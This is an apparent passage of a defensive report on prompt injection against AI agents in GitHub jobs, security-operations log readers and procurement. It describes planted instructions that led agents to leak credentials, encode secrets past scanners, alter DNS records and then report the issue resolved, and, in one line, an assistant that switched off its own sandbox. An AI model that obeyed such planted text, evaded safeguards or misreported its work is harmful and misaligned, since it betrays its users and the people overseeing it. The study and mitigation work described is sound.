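| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | The Anthropic key and the GitHub token, posted as "findings" | $100 | Rated it critical (9.4 out of 10) and blocked one tool |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title and comments of an issue | The Gemini key, posted as a public comment | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's standing instructions |
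| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | A hidden comment in an issue | Four credentials, including a GitHub token, in a change to the repository | $500 | Called it a known architectural limitation |

The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person couldn't see the hidden text. GitHub had also put three safeguards around the agent, and the attack got past all of them. The first removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, but the program that launched those commands still held them, and the agent could read them there. The second scanned the output for credentials but didn't recognise them when they were encoded. The third was a firewall that restricted outgoing connections, but it had to let the agent reach GitHub to do its work, and the attacker could read the credentials there.

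None of the three companies published a security advisory or requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Many companies use that catalogue to find out which software to update, so a customer whose workflow was set to use an older version of one of these components might never hear of the problem.

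The vendors did confirm the findings and pay for them. GitHub told the researchers that their work had "sparked some great internal discussions", and in March it had published plans to limit which jobs can use a secret and to control outgoing connections. A CVE is also an awkward fit for a weakness that comes from putting an agent, strangers' text and secrets in one job, because no software version ends the weakness. That argument is weaker for Anthropic, which changed its component and so had an update that customers needed. Guan also objects to the repairs, because Google's warnings leave the Gemini agent with the same tools, and Anthropic blocked one tool instead of allowing only those that a security review requires.

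### A check that trusted every bot

Projects that kept Claude Code Action's default restriction were also at risk. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains how a stranger could get past it. Before starting, the component checked whether the account that triggered it could change the project, but it let through all GitHub Apps, the automated accounts that administrators install in their repositories.

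But anyone can create a GitHub App, and an app can open an issue in any public repository, even one where nobody has installed it, so an attacker's app passed the check. Only one of the component's two modes also verified that the account belonged to a human, and sorting jobs used the other mode.

The rest of the attack resembled Clinejection. RyotaK's issue imitated an error message, and Claude tried to recover by following the instructions in it. Claude read the job's environment variables and wrote them into the public issue, including the credentials the job used to prove its identity to other services. An attacker could use these to get a token from Anthropic's server that allowed changes to the project's code. Claude Code Action's own repository ran a similar job, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached every project that used it.

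RyotaK, of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January by refusing apps by default. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total. RyotaK published the details on 1 June.

The four-day repair covered only the check on who could start a job. RyotaK had also found that Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. Anthropic's documentation called that setting risky, but said it could be acceptable for jobs with very limited permissions, such as labelling issues. RyotaK showed that an attacker could use even the permission needed to label issues to edit a trusted user's issue after that user had asked Claude for help, and so feed instructions to a second, more powerful job. Anthropic closed this route and several others between February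 and April, through repeated rounds of fixes and new bypasses. By June RyotaK had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

Microsoft found another gap in the same component in April. When outsiders could start a job, Anthropic ran the agent's shell commands in an isolated environment without secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside it. The researchers presented their request for the Anthropic key as part of a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form, so neither the model nor GitHub's secret scanner recognised it as a credential. Anthropic blocked this route on 5 May, six days after Microsoft reported it.

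### The August findings on three vendors' agents

Elad Meged of Novee Security, which builds AI agents to test other companies' defences, attacked the vendors' own repositories in the configurations that the vendors ship or recommend. Meged presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) gives Meged's account.

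At Anthropic, a GitHub issue led to code running in the job and GitHub and Anthropic credentials being stolen. Anthropic patched the flaw several times, and Meged says that each patch revealed where the boundary now lay and so where to look next. A later version of the attack hid the stolen data in requests to a page the attacker controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Anthropic assigned a CVE this time, as eSecurity Planet reports in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

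The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Meged used the settings that Google recommends for jobs that read untrusted text, and found that Gemini CLI did not enforce one of the configured restrictions when a command ran, so the agent could read credentials from the program that had started it. The flaw in OpenAI's Codex was in a job that looks for duplicate issues in two stages. The first agent could leave a file in the shared workspace that the second agent would treat as trusted instructions. Codex's sandbox protected a list of sensitive locations, but the list didn't cover everything that a later stage would trust.

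All three vendors have issued fixes. Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with similar configurations, and each owner has to check their own workflows.

### Was the model or the surrounding software at fault?

Meged and Guan both mostly blame the design around the model. In Meged's view, prompt injection only delivered the attack, and the real flaws were in how the software decided what to trust. A command is approved because it only reads data, and the software then publishes the output by default, though each decision is reasonable by itself.

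The model's behaviour still contributed to almost every attack. Khan's and RyotaK's attacks would have stopped at the first step if the model had ignored the false error messages. The Comment and Control attacks also needed a model that obeyed instructions in a title or a comment. Newer models follow planted instructions less often than the one Cline used, so some of the exact texts used in these attacks would probably fail today.

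Tenable (2026) found that when Claude Code Action worked on an outsider's pull request, it loaded settings from that version of the project and started any MCP server named there without asking. The outsider's program then ran with access to all the job's secrets, regardless of how the model behaved. Anthropic has fixed this flaw too.

In the other cases, better software would have prevented the attack even if the model followed any stranger's instructions. Cline's agent, for example, couldn't have reached the cache without a shell. But software controls have failed too. GitHub's three safeguards, Anthropic's successive patches and OpenAI's list of protected locations were all meant to control what an agent could do with secrets within its reach, and researchers found a way around each of them. Keeping the secret out of the job is a much stronger protection.

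Even that wasn't enough for Cline, because the publishing tokens were in a different job that relied on cached files the first job could change. Meged therefore advises teams to trace every path from something an agent can influence to a later stage that has greater privileges.

### Steering an agent that keeps its secrets

An attacker may not need to steal a credential if the agent will use it on request. GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, a newer system for running agents in GitHub jobs, to guard against credential theft. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent runs in its own container behind a firewall, its tool calls go through a separate gateway, and its requests to the language model go through a proxy. This keeps keys away from the agent, so it can't reveal them.

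In July 2026 the security firm Noma published an attack on this system called GitLost. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that read an issue's title and text when the issue was assigned, then replied with a public comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Once an automated process had assigned it, the agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted the contents in its public reply. A small change in the wording of the request got past GitHub's guardrails against this.

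No credential left the system, and the agent used only tools that the workflow had given it. Levi's demonstration ran in test repositories and depended on an owner letting an agent that talked to the public also read private code. GitHub could fairly call that a configuration mistake, but it is an easy one to make because an agent is more useful when it can look things up in related projects. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported at the time that, according to Noma, the flaw had no fix in code and that GitHub had not documented it.

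The same can happen to a person's agent. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code and running builds, and Microsoft's MCP server lets a developer's agent use it with the developer's permissions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes an attack that the company Manifold Security published in July. Someone who can contribute to one project opens an ordinary-looking pull request with a hidden comment in its description. A reviewer asks an agent to check the pull request. The agent follows the hidden text, starts a build in another project, reads a confidential wiki page that the attacker can't open, and posts it as a comment on the pull request.

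Microsoft had a defence called spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. The tools for reading wiki pages and build logs used it, but the tool that returned pull requests didn't. Using it there would have made the attack harder but not impossible. The Hacker News confirmed on 21 July that the current code still had this gap. Microsoft had acknowledged and assessed the report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*.

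The attack also needed a reviewer with more access than the attacker, and an agent that could use its tools without asking for permission. Manifold thinks it is normal for the reviewer to have more access, since senior staff tend to review the work of junior staff. Agents that act without asking may become more common as companies automate reviews. Hellem (2026), in *Copilot Code Reviews for Azure Repos is generally available*, announced on 20 November that GitHub Copilot can now review pull requests in Azure's code repositories. Nobody has shown that the attack works on this separate product, but it too reads text written by the pull request's author.

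Stealing credentials from an agent and steering the agent call for different responses. A stolen token works until somebody cancels it, and Cline discovered that a token it thought it had cancelled eight days earlier still worked. An attacker who steers an agent can do only what that agent's tools allow, and loses access when the job ends. But the company has no stolen key to cancel, and any document the agent has published stays public. Keeping credentials away from the agent prevents theft but not steering. To limit steering, the company has to restrict what the agent's account can read and where the agent's output goes.

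### A safer job for sorting issues

Microsoft recommends a rule for AI jobs that resembles Willison's test for assistants, except that the rule's third condition also covers the ability to change things. The table applies the rule to a job like Cline's, using the fixes that Khan, Microsoft and GitHub propose.

| Part of the job | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone can start the sorting job by posting an issue. Only maintainers can start an agent that edits code, and it ignores text edited after their request |
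| What the agent can read | The issue, the repository and the web | The issue and this one public repository |
| Tools | Shell commands, file editing, web access | Reading, and choosing a label from a fixed list |
| Secrets | The AI provider's key in the environment, and a token that can edit any issue | None within the agent's reach. A proxy adds the provider's key, and a separate step without AI checks the label and applies it |
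| Release | A nightly job takes packages from the shared cache and holds tokens that can publish real versions | A separate job with no agent and no cache publishes approved code after a maintainer confirms it. Test versions have their own publisher and tokens |

The labelling step is separate because of RyotaK's finding. GitHub's permission for labelling issues also allows editing them, so an agent with the token could rewrite what other people had posted. Fixed software that accepts only a label from the list does not give a stranger that power. The provider's key should also be used only for this job, so that the company can cancel it without stopping other work and notice if somebody uses it elsewhere.

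GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes another control that GitHub offers. An owner can list the repositories an agent may reach and set a minimum level of trust for the text it reads, for example only text from members and collaborators. The list of repositories would have stopped GitLost. The minimum trust level suits an agent that fixes bugs, but it would hide strangers' issues from an agent meant to sort them.

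The safer job only attaches labels, whereas Cline's agent could run the code to reproduce a bug and search the web for similar reports. A team that wants an agent to reproduce bugs can run it on a disposable machine that has no secrets or outgoing connections and shares no files with later jobs. A maintainer would then read the agent's report before anything else acts on it. A planted instruction could still make the report wrong or get a trivial issue labelled urgent, which would waste a few minutes of a maintainer's time.

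## Can attackers steer security and operations assistants through the logs they read?

Servers record the user names people try, the web addresses they request and the errors they cause, even when the attempt fails, so an attacker who can't get in can still get text to an AI assistant that reads the logs by typing it into the login page. A security team can't block this text the way a software project can stop its agent from reading strangers' bug reports, because much of the useful content in logs comes from strangers.

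### What these assistants do, and with which rights

Most alerts in a security operations centre (SOC) are false, but an analyst still has to check each one. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an assistant they built during fourteen months in a university's SOC, where two doctoral students from the team worked regular shifts. If an alert flags a campus computer for contacting a suspicious internet address, for example, the assistant looks up the address on outside threat-intelligence services. It then searches the SIEM, the central store of logs, for the computer that made the contact, and does further lookups to identify the device and its owner. The assistant drafts a report in the format the analysts already use, and an analyst decides whether to close the ticket.

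An operations assistant does similar work when a system breaks. An alert about a rise in failed web requests, for example, might prompt it to collect logs and performance measurements, look for the cause and propose a repair. Either a person or the assistant then carries out the repair. Schneier on Security's *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* notes that some commercial tools answer an administrator's question by implementing the fix automatically.

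According to Patel, a SOC assistant usually acts through one or more service accounts connected to the SIEM, the ticketing system and the software that monitors employees' computers. Read-only rights let those accounts look things up. Response rights also let them make changes, and products differ widely in how much they can change. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reviews emails that employees report as suspicious. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study, explains that the agent resolves the reports it judges harmless, so analysts spend no time on them. The security company Tenet tested an arrangement at the far end of that range in 2026, in which an agent is connected to Cloudflare, a company that filters and carries traffic for websites. SC Media describes the test in *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*.

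| Assistant | What it reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The university's assistant | Tickets, the SIEM, device records, outside reputation services | Nothing in the SOC's systems |
| Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent | Emails that employees report | It closes reports it judges harmless |
| A Cursor agent with Cloudflare's MCP connections | Records of requests that the firewall blocked | The company's Cloudflare settings, including where its web and email traffic goes |

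The university's assistant can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that goes wrong wastes one investigation. Its language model runs on a machine inside the SOC, so the names of people and computers are not sent to an outside AI provider.

Closing a report determines whether anybody will look at the evidence, though it may not seem to require permission to respond because it changes no computer or account. Patel also describes setups where an analyst can type "quarantine this host" or "disable this user" and the assistant does it. Patel says many companies don't record whether a person or the AI chose the step.

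### False leads

*Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, from the security company LevelBlue, describes 2025 tests in which its SpiderLabs research team asked chatbots to summarise log entries with instructions hidden in them. When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text describing itself, which the web server logs unchanged. A researcher used this text to tell any later reader to replace the IP address the request came from and not to mention the change. The chatbot's summary gave the false address. The attack also worked when the instructions were in the URL of the requested page and, with a different model, when they were in the user name of a failed SSH login.

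LevelBlue withheld another test, *Scenario 3*, until 2026 while Microsoft assessed it. The test used the record that Windows makes of a failed logon. The researcher had read that user names could have at most 20 characters, which would leave little room for an instruction, but Windows recorded all 120 characters of a test name and another 120 in the domain field. The resulting summary named the payroll department's workstation as the source of the failed logon and recommended investigating an unrelated address. An analyst might investigate the payroll computer while the real attack continued elsewhere.

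Microsoft decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That is defensible, since a log should record what somebody typed. The original entry also still held the true address, so an analyst who opened it would see the discrepancy. But people use summaries to avoid opening the original. LevelBlue doesn't name the models, shows only one answer per test and didn't warn the chatbots about untrusted text, so its tests show that chatbots can produce a misleading summary, but not how often they would.

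### Missed attacks

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often text planted in logs steers an assistant. They generated logs of common attacks, planted text in a field that an attacker would control, and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. They tested each combination of trick, task and defence on 120 malicious entries.

A plain command to ignore earlier instructions never got an attack labelled benign. A note forged to look like it came from a SOC administrator, with the claim that the entry was on an approved list, got 68% of the attacks labelled benign. That fell to 15% when the researchers marked each field and told the model that the fields contained untrusted data.

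Summaries were easier to distort. The most effective trick imitated the end of the log and added a verdict, and 96% of the resulting summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None of these summaries labelled the event benign, so a monitoring tool that searched for that label would have missed the problem. When the model was restricted to ready-made sentences, the success rate was still 38%. The strongest defence cut the average success rate across all tricks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

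Newer models resist manipulation better, but plausible false accounts still mislead them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and had two of Google's Gemini models decide which alerts analysts should see. The models had instructions to treat every field as untrusted. Fixed commands planted in the logs changed the outcome of one case with the smaller model and none with Gemini 4.

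Canale then had another AI model play the attacker. It could write only in fields that a real intruder controls, saw only the verdict, and could try again. The texts that worked were cover stories, such as one that described a debugging program as authorised for an urgent repair and another that gave a ticket number as justification. The smaller model had dismissed 19 of the 46 attacks without any planted text, and the attacker got it to dismiss 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 had dismissed 4 of 28 without planted text. The attacker got it to dismiss 17% of the rest on the first attempt and no more after that.

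A real intruder rarely sees an assistant's verdict, so the figure for eight attempts probably overstates the danger, but the result for a single attempt doesn't depend on feedback. Telling the model to treat the log as data doesn't help much here because a cover story contains false information rather than instructions. A human analyst could believe the story too, but might call the team that supposedly authorised the repair. An assistant can make a similar check by looking up the ticket in a system that the intruder can't write to.

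### Harmful fixes: Agentjacking and Ghostjacking

A false summary does harm only if somebody relies on it, but when the assistant can also act, planted text can cause damage directly. That text doesn't have to come from a break-in attempt.

Sentry, an error-monitoring service, collects reports from its customers' programs, including web pages open in visitors' browsers. Those pages need a key to send reports, and anyone can read it in the page's code. Tenet used such a key to submit a fake error report containing what looked like Sentry's own advice on fixing the problem. When a developer asked a coding assistant to investigate, Sentry's MCP server passed the text to the assistant. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say such text reaches agents "as trusted system output". The assistant then ran the recommended command, which downloaded Tenet's package and ran it with the developer's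 permissions.

Tenet published the attack in June 2026 under the name Agentjacking. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys, and that assistants at more than 100 organisations, including a Fortune 100 technology company, ran its harmless test package. The attack therefore worked outside the laboratory, although Tenet is the only source for the count. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) gives a success rate of 85%. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it.

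Tenet told Sentry on 3 June. Callahan reports that by 12 June Sentry had added a filter that blocks the specific text Tenet had used, but that it declined to change the platform itself, calling such a change "technically not defensible". This is partly reasonable, because Sentry has to accept reports from any visitor's browser, and a genuine error message can contain almost anything, including commands. But Sentry also runs the MCP server that hands the reports to agents, and it could mark there which parts an outsider may have written. Similar marking made the forged administrator's note much less effective in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. It would not have ruled out the attack on Sentry's users, but it would probably have made it fail more often.

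In August, at the DEF CON security conference, Tenet presented a set of attacks it calls Ghostjacking. The Cloudflare version begins with a request that Cloudflare's firewall correctly blocks. The firewall logs the request word for word, including the line that identifies the browser, which the attacker has written to look like a security scanner's finding. Somebody later asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests. In Tenet's demonstration, a Cursor agent read the false finding and changed the company's DNS records, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find a domain, to fix the supposed problem. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that web traffic and email could then go to the attacker's domain, and that the agent reported the issue as resolved.

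The firewall worked as intended and the agent used only permissions it had, so this is another confused deputy attack. It is also hard to detect, because a DNS record change made by an authorised account looks like routine administration.

Tenet's nine-in-ten success rate is for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. Tenet demonstrated Ghostjacking itself, and the coverage of its talk describes no real victim.

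Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to be based on how many of them use the platforms, since Cloudflare serves 42% and Datadog 48%. But a customer is exposed only once it connects an agent that can both read the logs and act. SC Media gives a more useful figure of at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare set-up, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Tenet began publicly selling protection against rogue agents in June, so it has a commercial interest in large estimates of the danger.

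Tenet's attack through Datadog, a monitoring service, resembled Agentjacking. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys in public, used one to plant an "urgent diagnostic" alert, and got Claude Code to run a command that stole cloud credentials. On Sentry, Tenet found that Seer, Sentry's own AI, read the fake report and included the attacker's fix in its analysis. The coding assistant then received the fix as Seer's finding. Using Seer as a second opinion would in this case have made the attacker's text more convincing.

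Tenet says the three platforms cannot close the gap themselves, and recommends blocking an agent's outgoing connections by default. That would stop the malicious download and the theft of credentials, but not the attack on the DNS records if the agent were still allowed to contact Cloudflare and change them, because the harmful change is an ordinary request to Cloudflare.

### How often does a planted fix work?

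Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University tested the same weakness in operations assistants, with many more trials, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026). They assume the attacker has no password and no knowledge of the system. The attacker sends a public website many faulty requests, such as requests for pages that don't exist. Each request carries a short text that gives a plausible cause for the errors and a remedy. The errors also trigger the alert that starts the assistant, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for someone to ask it a question.

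The attacker's remedies were to add a malicious software source, roll a program back to a version with known flaws, or weaken a security setting. The researchers tested them on three sample applications, using two kinds of agent and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). The agent proposed or carried out the attacker's remedy in 90% of 180 trials. GPT-4.1 resisted the attacks better than GPT-4o, but they still succeeded against it 84% of the time.

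Ten standard prompt injections, which tried to override the agent's task, all failed, and the agent often recognised them as hostile. Three existing tools for detecting prompt injection did not reliably stop the planted remedies. These remedies offer an agent dealing with a broken system an easy way to finish the job and, like Canale's cover stories, contain nothing that looks like an attempt to take over the model.

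The agents also added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer asked to approve the change would see accurate facts about the company's own system and have less reason to doubt the rest of the proposal.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence. Before the assistant goes live, their software sends a marker string through every public input and looks for it in the logs to identify the fields outsiders can write to. Once the assistant is running, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, so the agent sees that "User#12" failed to log in but not what that user typed. None of the 180 attacks worked against it, and the researchers found that the agents could still diagnose faults. The protection depends on finding every one of these fields in advance, which is easier for the company than for an outsider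 because the company has the source code.

The researchers expect their attack to work on SOC assistants too, though they did not test one. The defence may not transfer as well, because it removes text such as what a visitor typed into the address bar. Somebody repairing a website hardly needs that text, but it may be a security analyst's only sign of an attempted break-in, so removing it would hide the attack along with the planted text. A SOC could give the assistant labels instead of the raw text for its general overview, run conventional detection rules on the raw text, and keep the raw text available to people.

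### Outages and leaks

Attackers can also cause harm by tricking an assistant into taking a defensive action. LevelBlue's chatbot named the payroll workstation as the source of an attack. If an assistant with permission to isolate computers had reached the same conclusion, it might have cut that workstation off from the network on payday. Attackers have long been able to lock people out of accounts by deliberately entering wrong passwords, and an assistant that responds to suspicious logs gives them more ways to disrupt work. None of these studies measured how easily an attacker can cause an outage this way. The DNS change in Tenet's demonstration comes closest to an outage, because a company loses its website and email when its traffic is sent elsewhere.

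Logs can also leak sensitive data, because people type passwords into the user-name field by mistake and web addresses can contain tokens that keep a user signed in. Patel's example of an assistant that searched HR and payroll data shows that sensitive records can end up in a ticket even when the person who triggered the investigation is not an attacker.

An assistant with read-only rights can still leak data. The university's assistant has to send suspicious addresses to outside services to check their reputation, so an attacker might plant an instruction telling it to look up an "address" made of internal data. The assistant checks each tool's inputs against a set format, which makes this harder. A company could prevent it by having a fixed program, rather than the model, extract the addresses from the alert.

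### Do they work better than people?

Human triage is itself error-prone. In Microsoft's randomised trial, 167 security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails. Only 42% of the emails that unaided analysts called malicious actually were, and these analysts missed about a fifth of the malicious emails.

Analysts with the Phishing Triage Agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the agent's sorting, which let analysts review only the emails it had flagged, and the other 17% to its verdicts and explanations. The 6.5 figure also depends on the agent making no mistakes, as was the case on the trial's original emails. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious mail, the gain was 3.1 times.

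To see how people react to errors, Bono gave some malicious emails a false "harmless" verdict with a believable explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without the agent missed 17%. Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared has little benefit. The results also suggest that a person who has already seen the agent's verdict is a poor check on it. To find out how many attacks its agent dismisses, a company should send a random sample of the cleared emails to analysts without showing them the verdict.

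Microsoft sells the agent. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, makes a similar point about an earlier Microsoft trial in which novices worked 26% faster with the company's security assistant. The survey classes the result as an unblinded vendor evaluation, which is not equivalent to independent evidence.

The university study is smaller, but its researchers have no product to sell. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30% to 50% of their time per ticket, and analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The estimated saving relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took by hand, and they chose which tickets to use the assistant on.

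The most favourable accuracy figures come from Amazon Web Services. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, replayed patterns from 129 past incidents in test accounts and had the company's agent investigate 794 cases. It recognised 97.1% of real attacks, where experienced analysts typically catch 85% to 90%. It dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, within the analysts' range of 70% to 80%, although the paper's results by type of attack give an overall figure of only about 69%. The analysts' figures come from normal operations under time pressure, not from the same cases. The replayed attacks also contain no text written to fool an AI, so the test gives little evidence of how the agent would handle an intruder who plants such text.

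In other tests, models performed worse and made different kinds of mistakes. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five leading models 51 sets of computer logs. Several models were good at spotting data theft, but in the other tasks they frequently reported harmless activity as an attack, apparently because they treated unusual names or high volumes as suspicious. Larger models weren't always better. In Canale's simulation, the models instead dismissed real attacks. They removed about 90% of the false alarms from the analysts' queue, but Gemini 4 also removed 31% of the attacks that earlier detection had found, and the smaller model removed 44%. That test included no text planted by an attacker.

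The differences may come from the task. Anand and colleagues asked whether a set of logs contained an attack, whereas Canale's models decided whether an alert deserved an analyst's time. Neither study shows which mistake a company's own assistant will make, so the company would have to test it on its own alerts, including some staged attacks.

### Which response rights does this justify?

Canale found that the losses fell sharply when fixed software limited in advance what the model could decide. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. The model could close the others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. The complete system also had better detection before the model, so the model received cleaner alerts.

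Over three simulated two-day periods, detection found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. The other 25 depended on Gemini 4, which lost none of them, while false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. An AI attacker that used cover stories failed to hide any of the seven attacks it targeted. It got the alert closed twice, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that it couldn't influence.

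The clean result did not hold over three further periods, in which the model lost four attacks. The whole system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds that Canale had held back while tuning the detection rules. The rule limits what the model can throw away but does not help with attacks that the earlier stages miss. The simulated company also had every log in place, which is rare in real companies.

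The table sets the rights that companies give these assistants against the evidence.

| Right | What the tests found | What seems justified |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs and draft a report | Saves time, but planted text can distort a summary | Yes, with the original entries beside the summary |
| Sort the queue | Produced most of the gain in Microsoft's trial | Yes, if analysts also check a blind sample from the bottom |
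| Close alerts | Without limits, Gemini models lost 31% to 44% of detected attacks | Only for low-risk alerts, under a fixed rule |
| Isolate a computer or disable an account | Amazon's agent took more than a quarter of false alarms for attacks | A short isolation of an ordinary laptop, when a separate detection rule agrees |
| Change firewall or DNS settings, or install software | Planted fixes worked about nine times in ten | Prepare the change only, with no credential that can apply it |

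Isolation is the hardest of these to settle, because waiting gives an attacker time to act. In the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an attacker's agent began taking data within five minutes of starting its search. If an analyst needs twenty minutes to confirm an alert at night, the data is gone by then. Mistakenly isolating a laptop for half an hour inconveniences one employee, and the assistant or an analyst can reverse it.

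The separate rule matters because false explanations planted in a log don't affect a rule that counts connections to a known malicious server or compares a program with a list of known malware. An attacker who fools the assistant would also have to produce the pattern the rule looks for on that particular machine. The organisation has to keep a list of computers that the assistant may never isolate, starting with the servers that run payroll, email and the company's sign-in system.

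The speed argument is weaker for DNS records and firewall settings. A company rarely needs to change where its email goes within five minutes of reading a log entry, and mail that a wrong change has sent to an attacker can't be recalled. Cloudflare's read and write tools are separate in the setup Tenet tested, so a company can let an agent read blocked requests without connecting the write tool. An attacker could still fool the agent into recommending a malicious DNS record, but an administrator, who ideally knows that nobody requested the change, would decide whether to make it.

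## What can a procurement agent be led to buy, pay or disclose?

A procurement agent reads offers and invoices from suppliers, who profit from the organisation's purchases. Suppliers are invited to send this text, so a malicious one doesn't have to plant it somewhere like a server log. Even honest suppliers word their offers to win the order. The agent may also be able to make payments, which most other assistants cannot.

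### One purchase, from request to payment

Suppose an office manager asks for forty chairs. Somebody collects offers and chooses a supplier. If the company has never bought from this supplier, the finance department creates a supplier record with an address and a bank account. The purchasing system then sends an order, which commits the company to buy. When the chairs arrive, the warehouse counts them and enters a goods receipt. The supplier emails an invoice, and finance compares it with the order and the receipt, then pays it in the next payment run.

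Eftsure, which sells payment checks, reports in *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* that agents can already read invoices, match them to orders and prepare payment runs, and that some can start payments with little human oversight.

| Step | What an agent may do | Credentials it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier choice | Search the web, request and compare offers | A mailbox, and reading rights to contracts and past prices | It favours a supplier whose text steers it, or reveals the budget |
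| Order | Create and send the order | A buyer's role in the purchasing system | It commits money to the wrong goods, price or supplier |
| Goods receipt | Record that the goods arrived | A warehouse role in the purchasing system | It confirms a delivery that nobody counted |
| Invoice matching | Compare the invoice with the order and receipt | The invoice mailbox and a role in the finance system | It accepts a false invoice or follows text hidden in one |
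| Change of bank details | Update the supplier's account number | Write access to supplier records | Later payments go to a thief |
| Payment | Release a transfer or pay by card | A bank connection or a stored payment card | The money leaves and may not come back |

Changing a supplier's bank details may be the most dangerous step. The change has no amount, so a spending limit doesn't block it, and it affects every later payment to that supplier.

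### Separation of duties and three-way matching

Three-way matching compares the order, the receipt and the invoice. If a supplier bills for fifty chairs but delivers only forty, the receipt shows the shortfall. If it charges more than agreed, the order shows the right price. The method works because different people create the records. It is part of a broader rule, separation of duties, under which nobody can complete a purchase alone.

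*United States v. Arreola*, a 2008 decision by the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, describes a buyer at Los Alamos National Laboratory who got around that rule. The buyer entered false data in the supplier system, approved payment for three fake orders, had staff hand over the cheques and deposited them. All three orders were within the buyer's signing limit.

An agent that orders goods, records their arrival and approves the invoice has at least as much power as a human buyer who does all three, and it can be tricked into approving payment for goods that never arrived. For example, an invoice might contain a planted sentence saying that the delivery is complete. If the agent accepts this and enters a receipt, the order, receipt and invoice will match, even though the receipt only repeats the supplier's claim.

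Matching also doesn't check who owns the bank account. TechNadu's *Fabricated Entry, Real Payout* describes a fraud against the city of Baltimore that involved no AI agent. Someone submitted a forged contact form in the name of a real supplier's employee, with a private email address and false bank details. Three city employees approved the change without phoning the supplier. The city then sent two payments worth $1.5 million to the thief's account, and more than $800,000 of that is still missing. The three approvals added little protection because none of the employees checked the form against anything outside it.

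Eftsure recommends confirming every new payee and every change of bank details through a separate channel, no matter who or what requested it. An agent could prepare the change, but an employee would phone the supplier to confirm it, using a number the company already had.

The form of payment determines how much a mistake costs. A card company can often reverse a disputed charge. A bank can usually recover a transfer only while the money is still in the receiving account, and nobody can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency payment without the recipient's help.

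### Why a limit per order is not enough

Suppose an agent may place orders of up to 5,000 euros each without approval. It could then commit 49,000 euros without approval by placing ten orders of 4,900 euros.

People exploit such limits too. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Procurement Guidance* (2016) prohibits staff from splitting orders to stay under single-purchase or monthly limits. In a fraud scenario from the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General, a purchasing director issues an order for exactly $50,000, the signing limit for the job. An agent might split an order without intending to cheat. If the system refuses an order for 7,000 euros, two orders for 3,500 euros each would complete the task. Cursor's coding assistant similarly switched off its sandbox when the sandbox blocked a command. A written rule deters employees who fear losing their jobs, but for an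 agent the purchasing system itself has to add up the orders and check the total against the limit.

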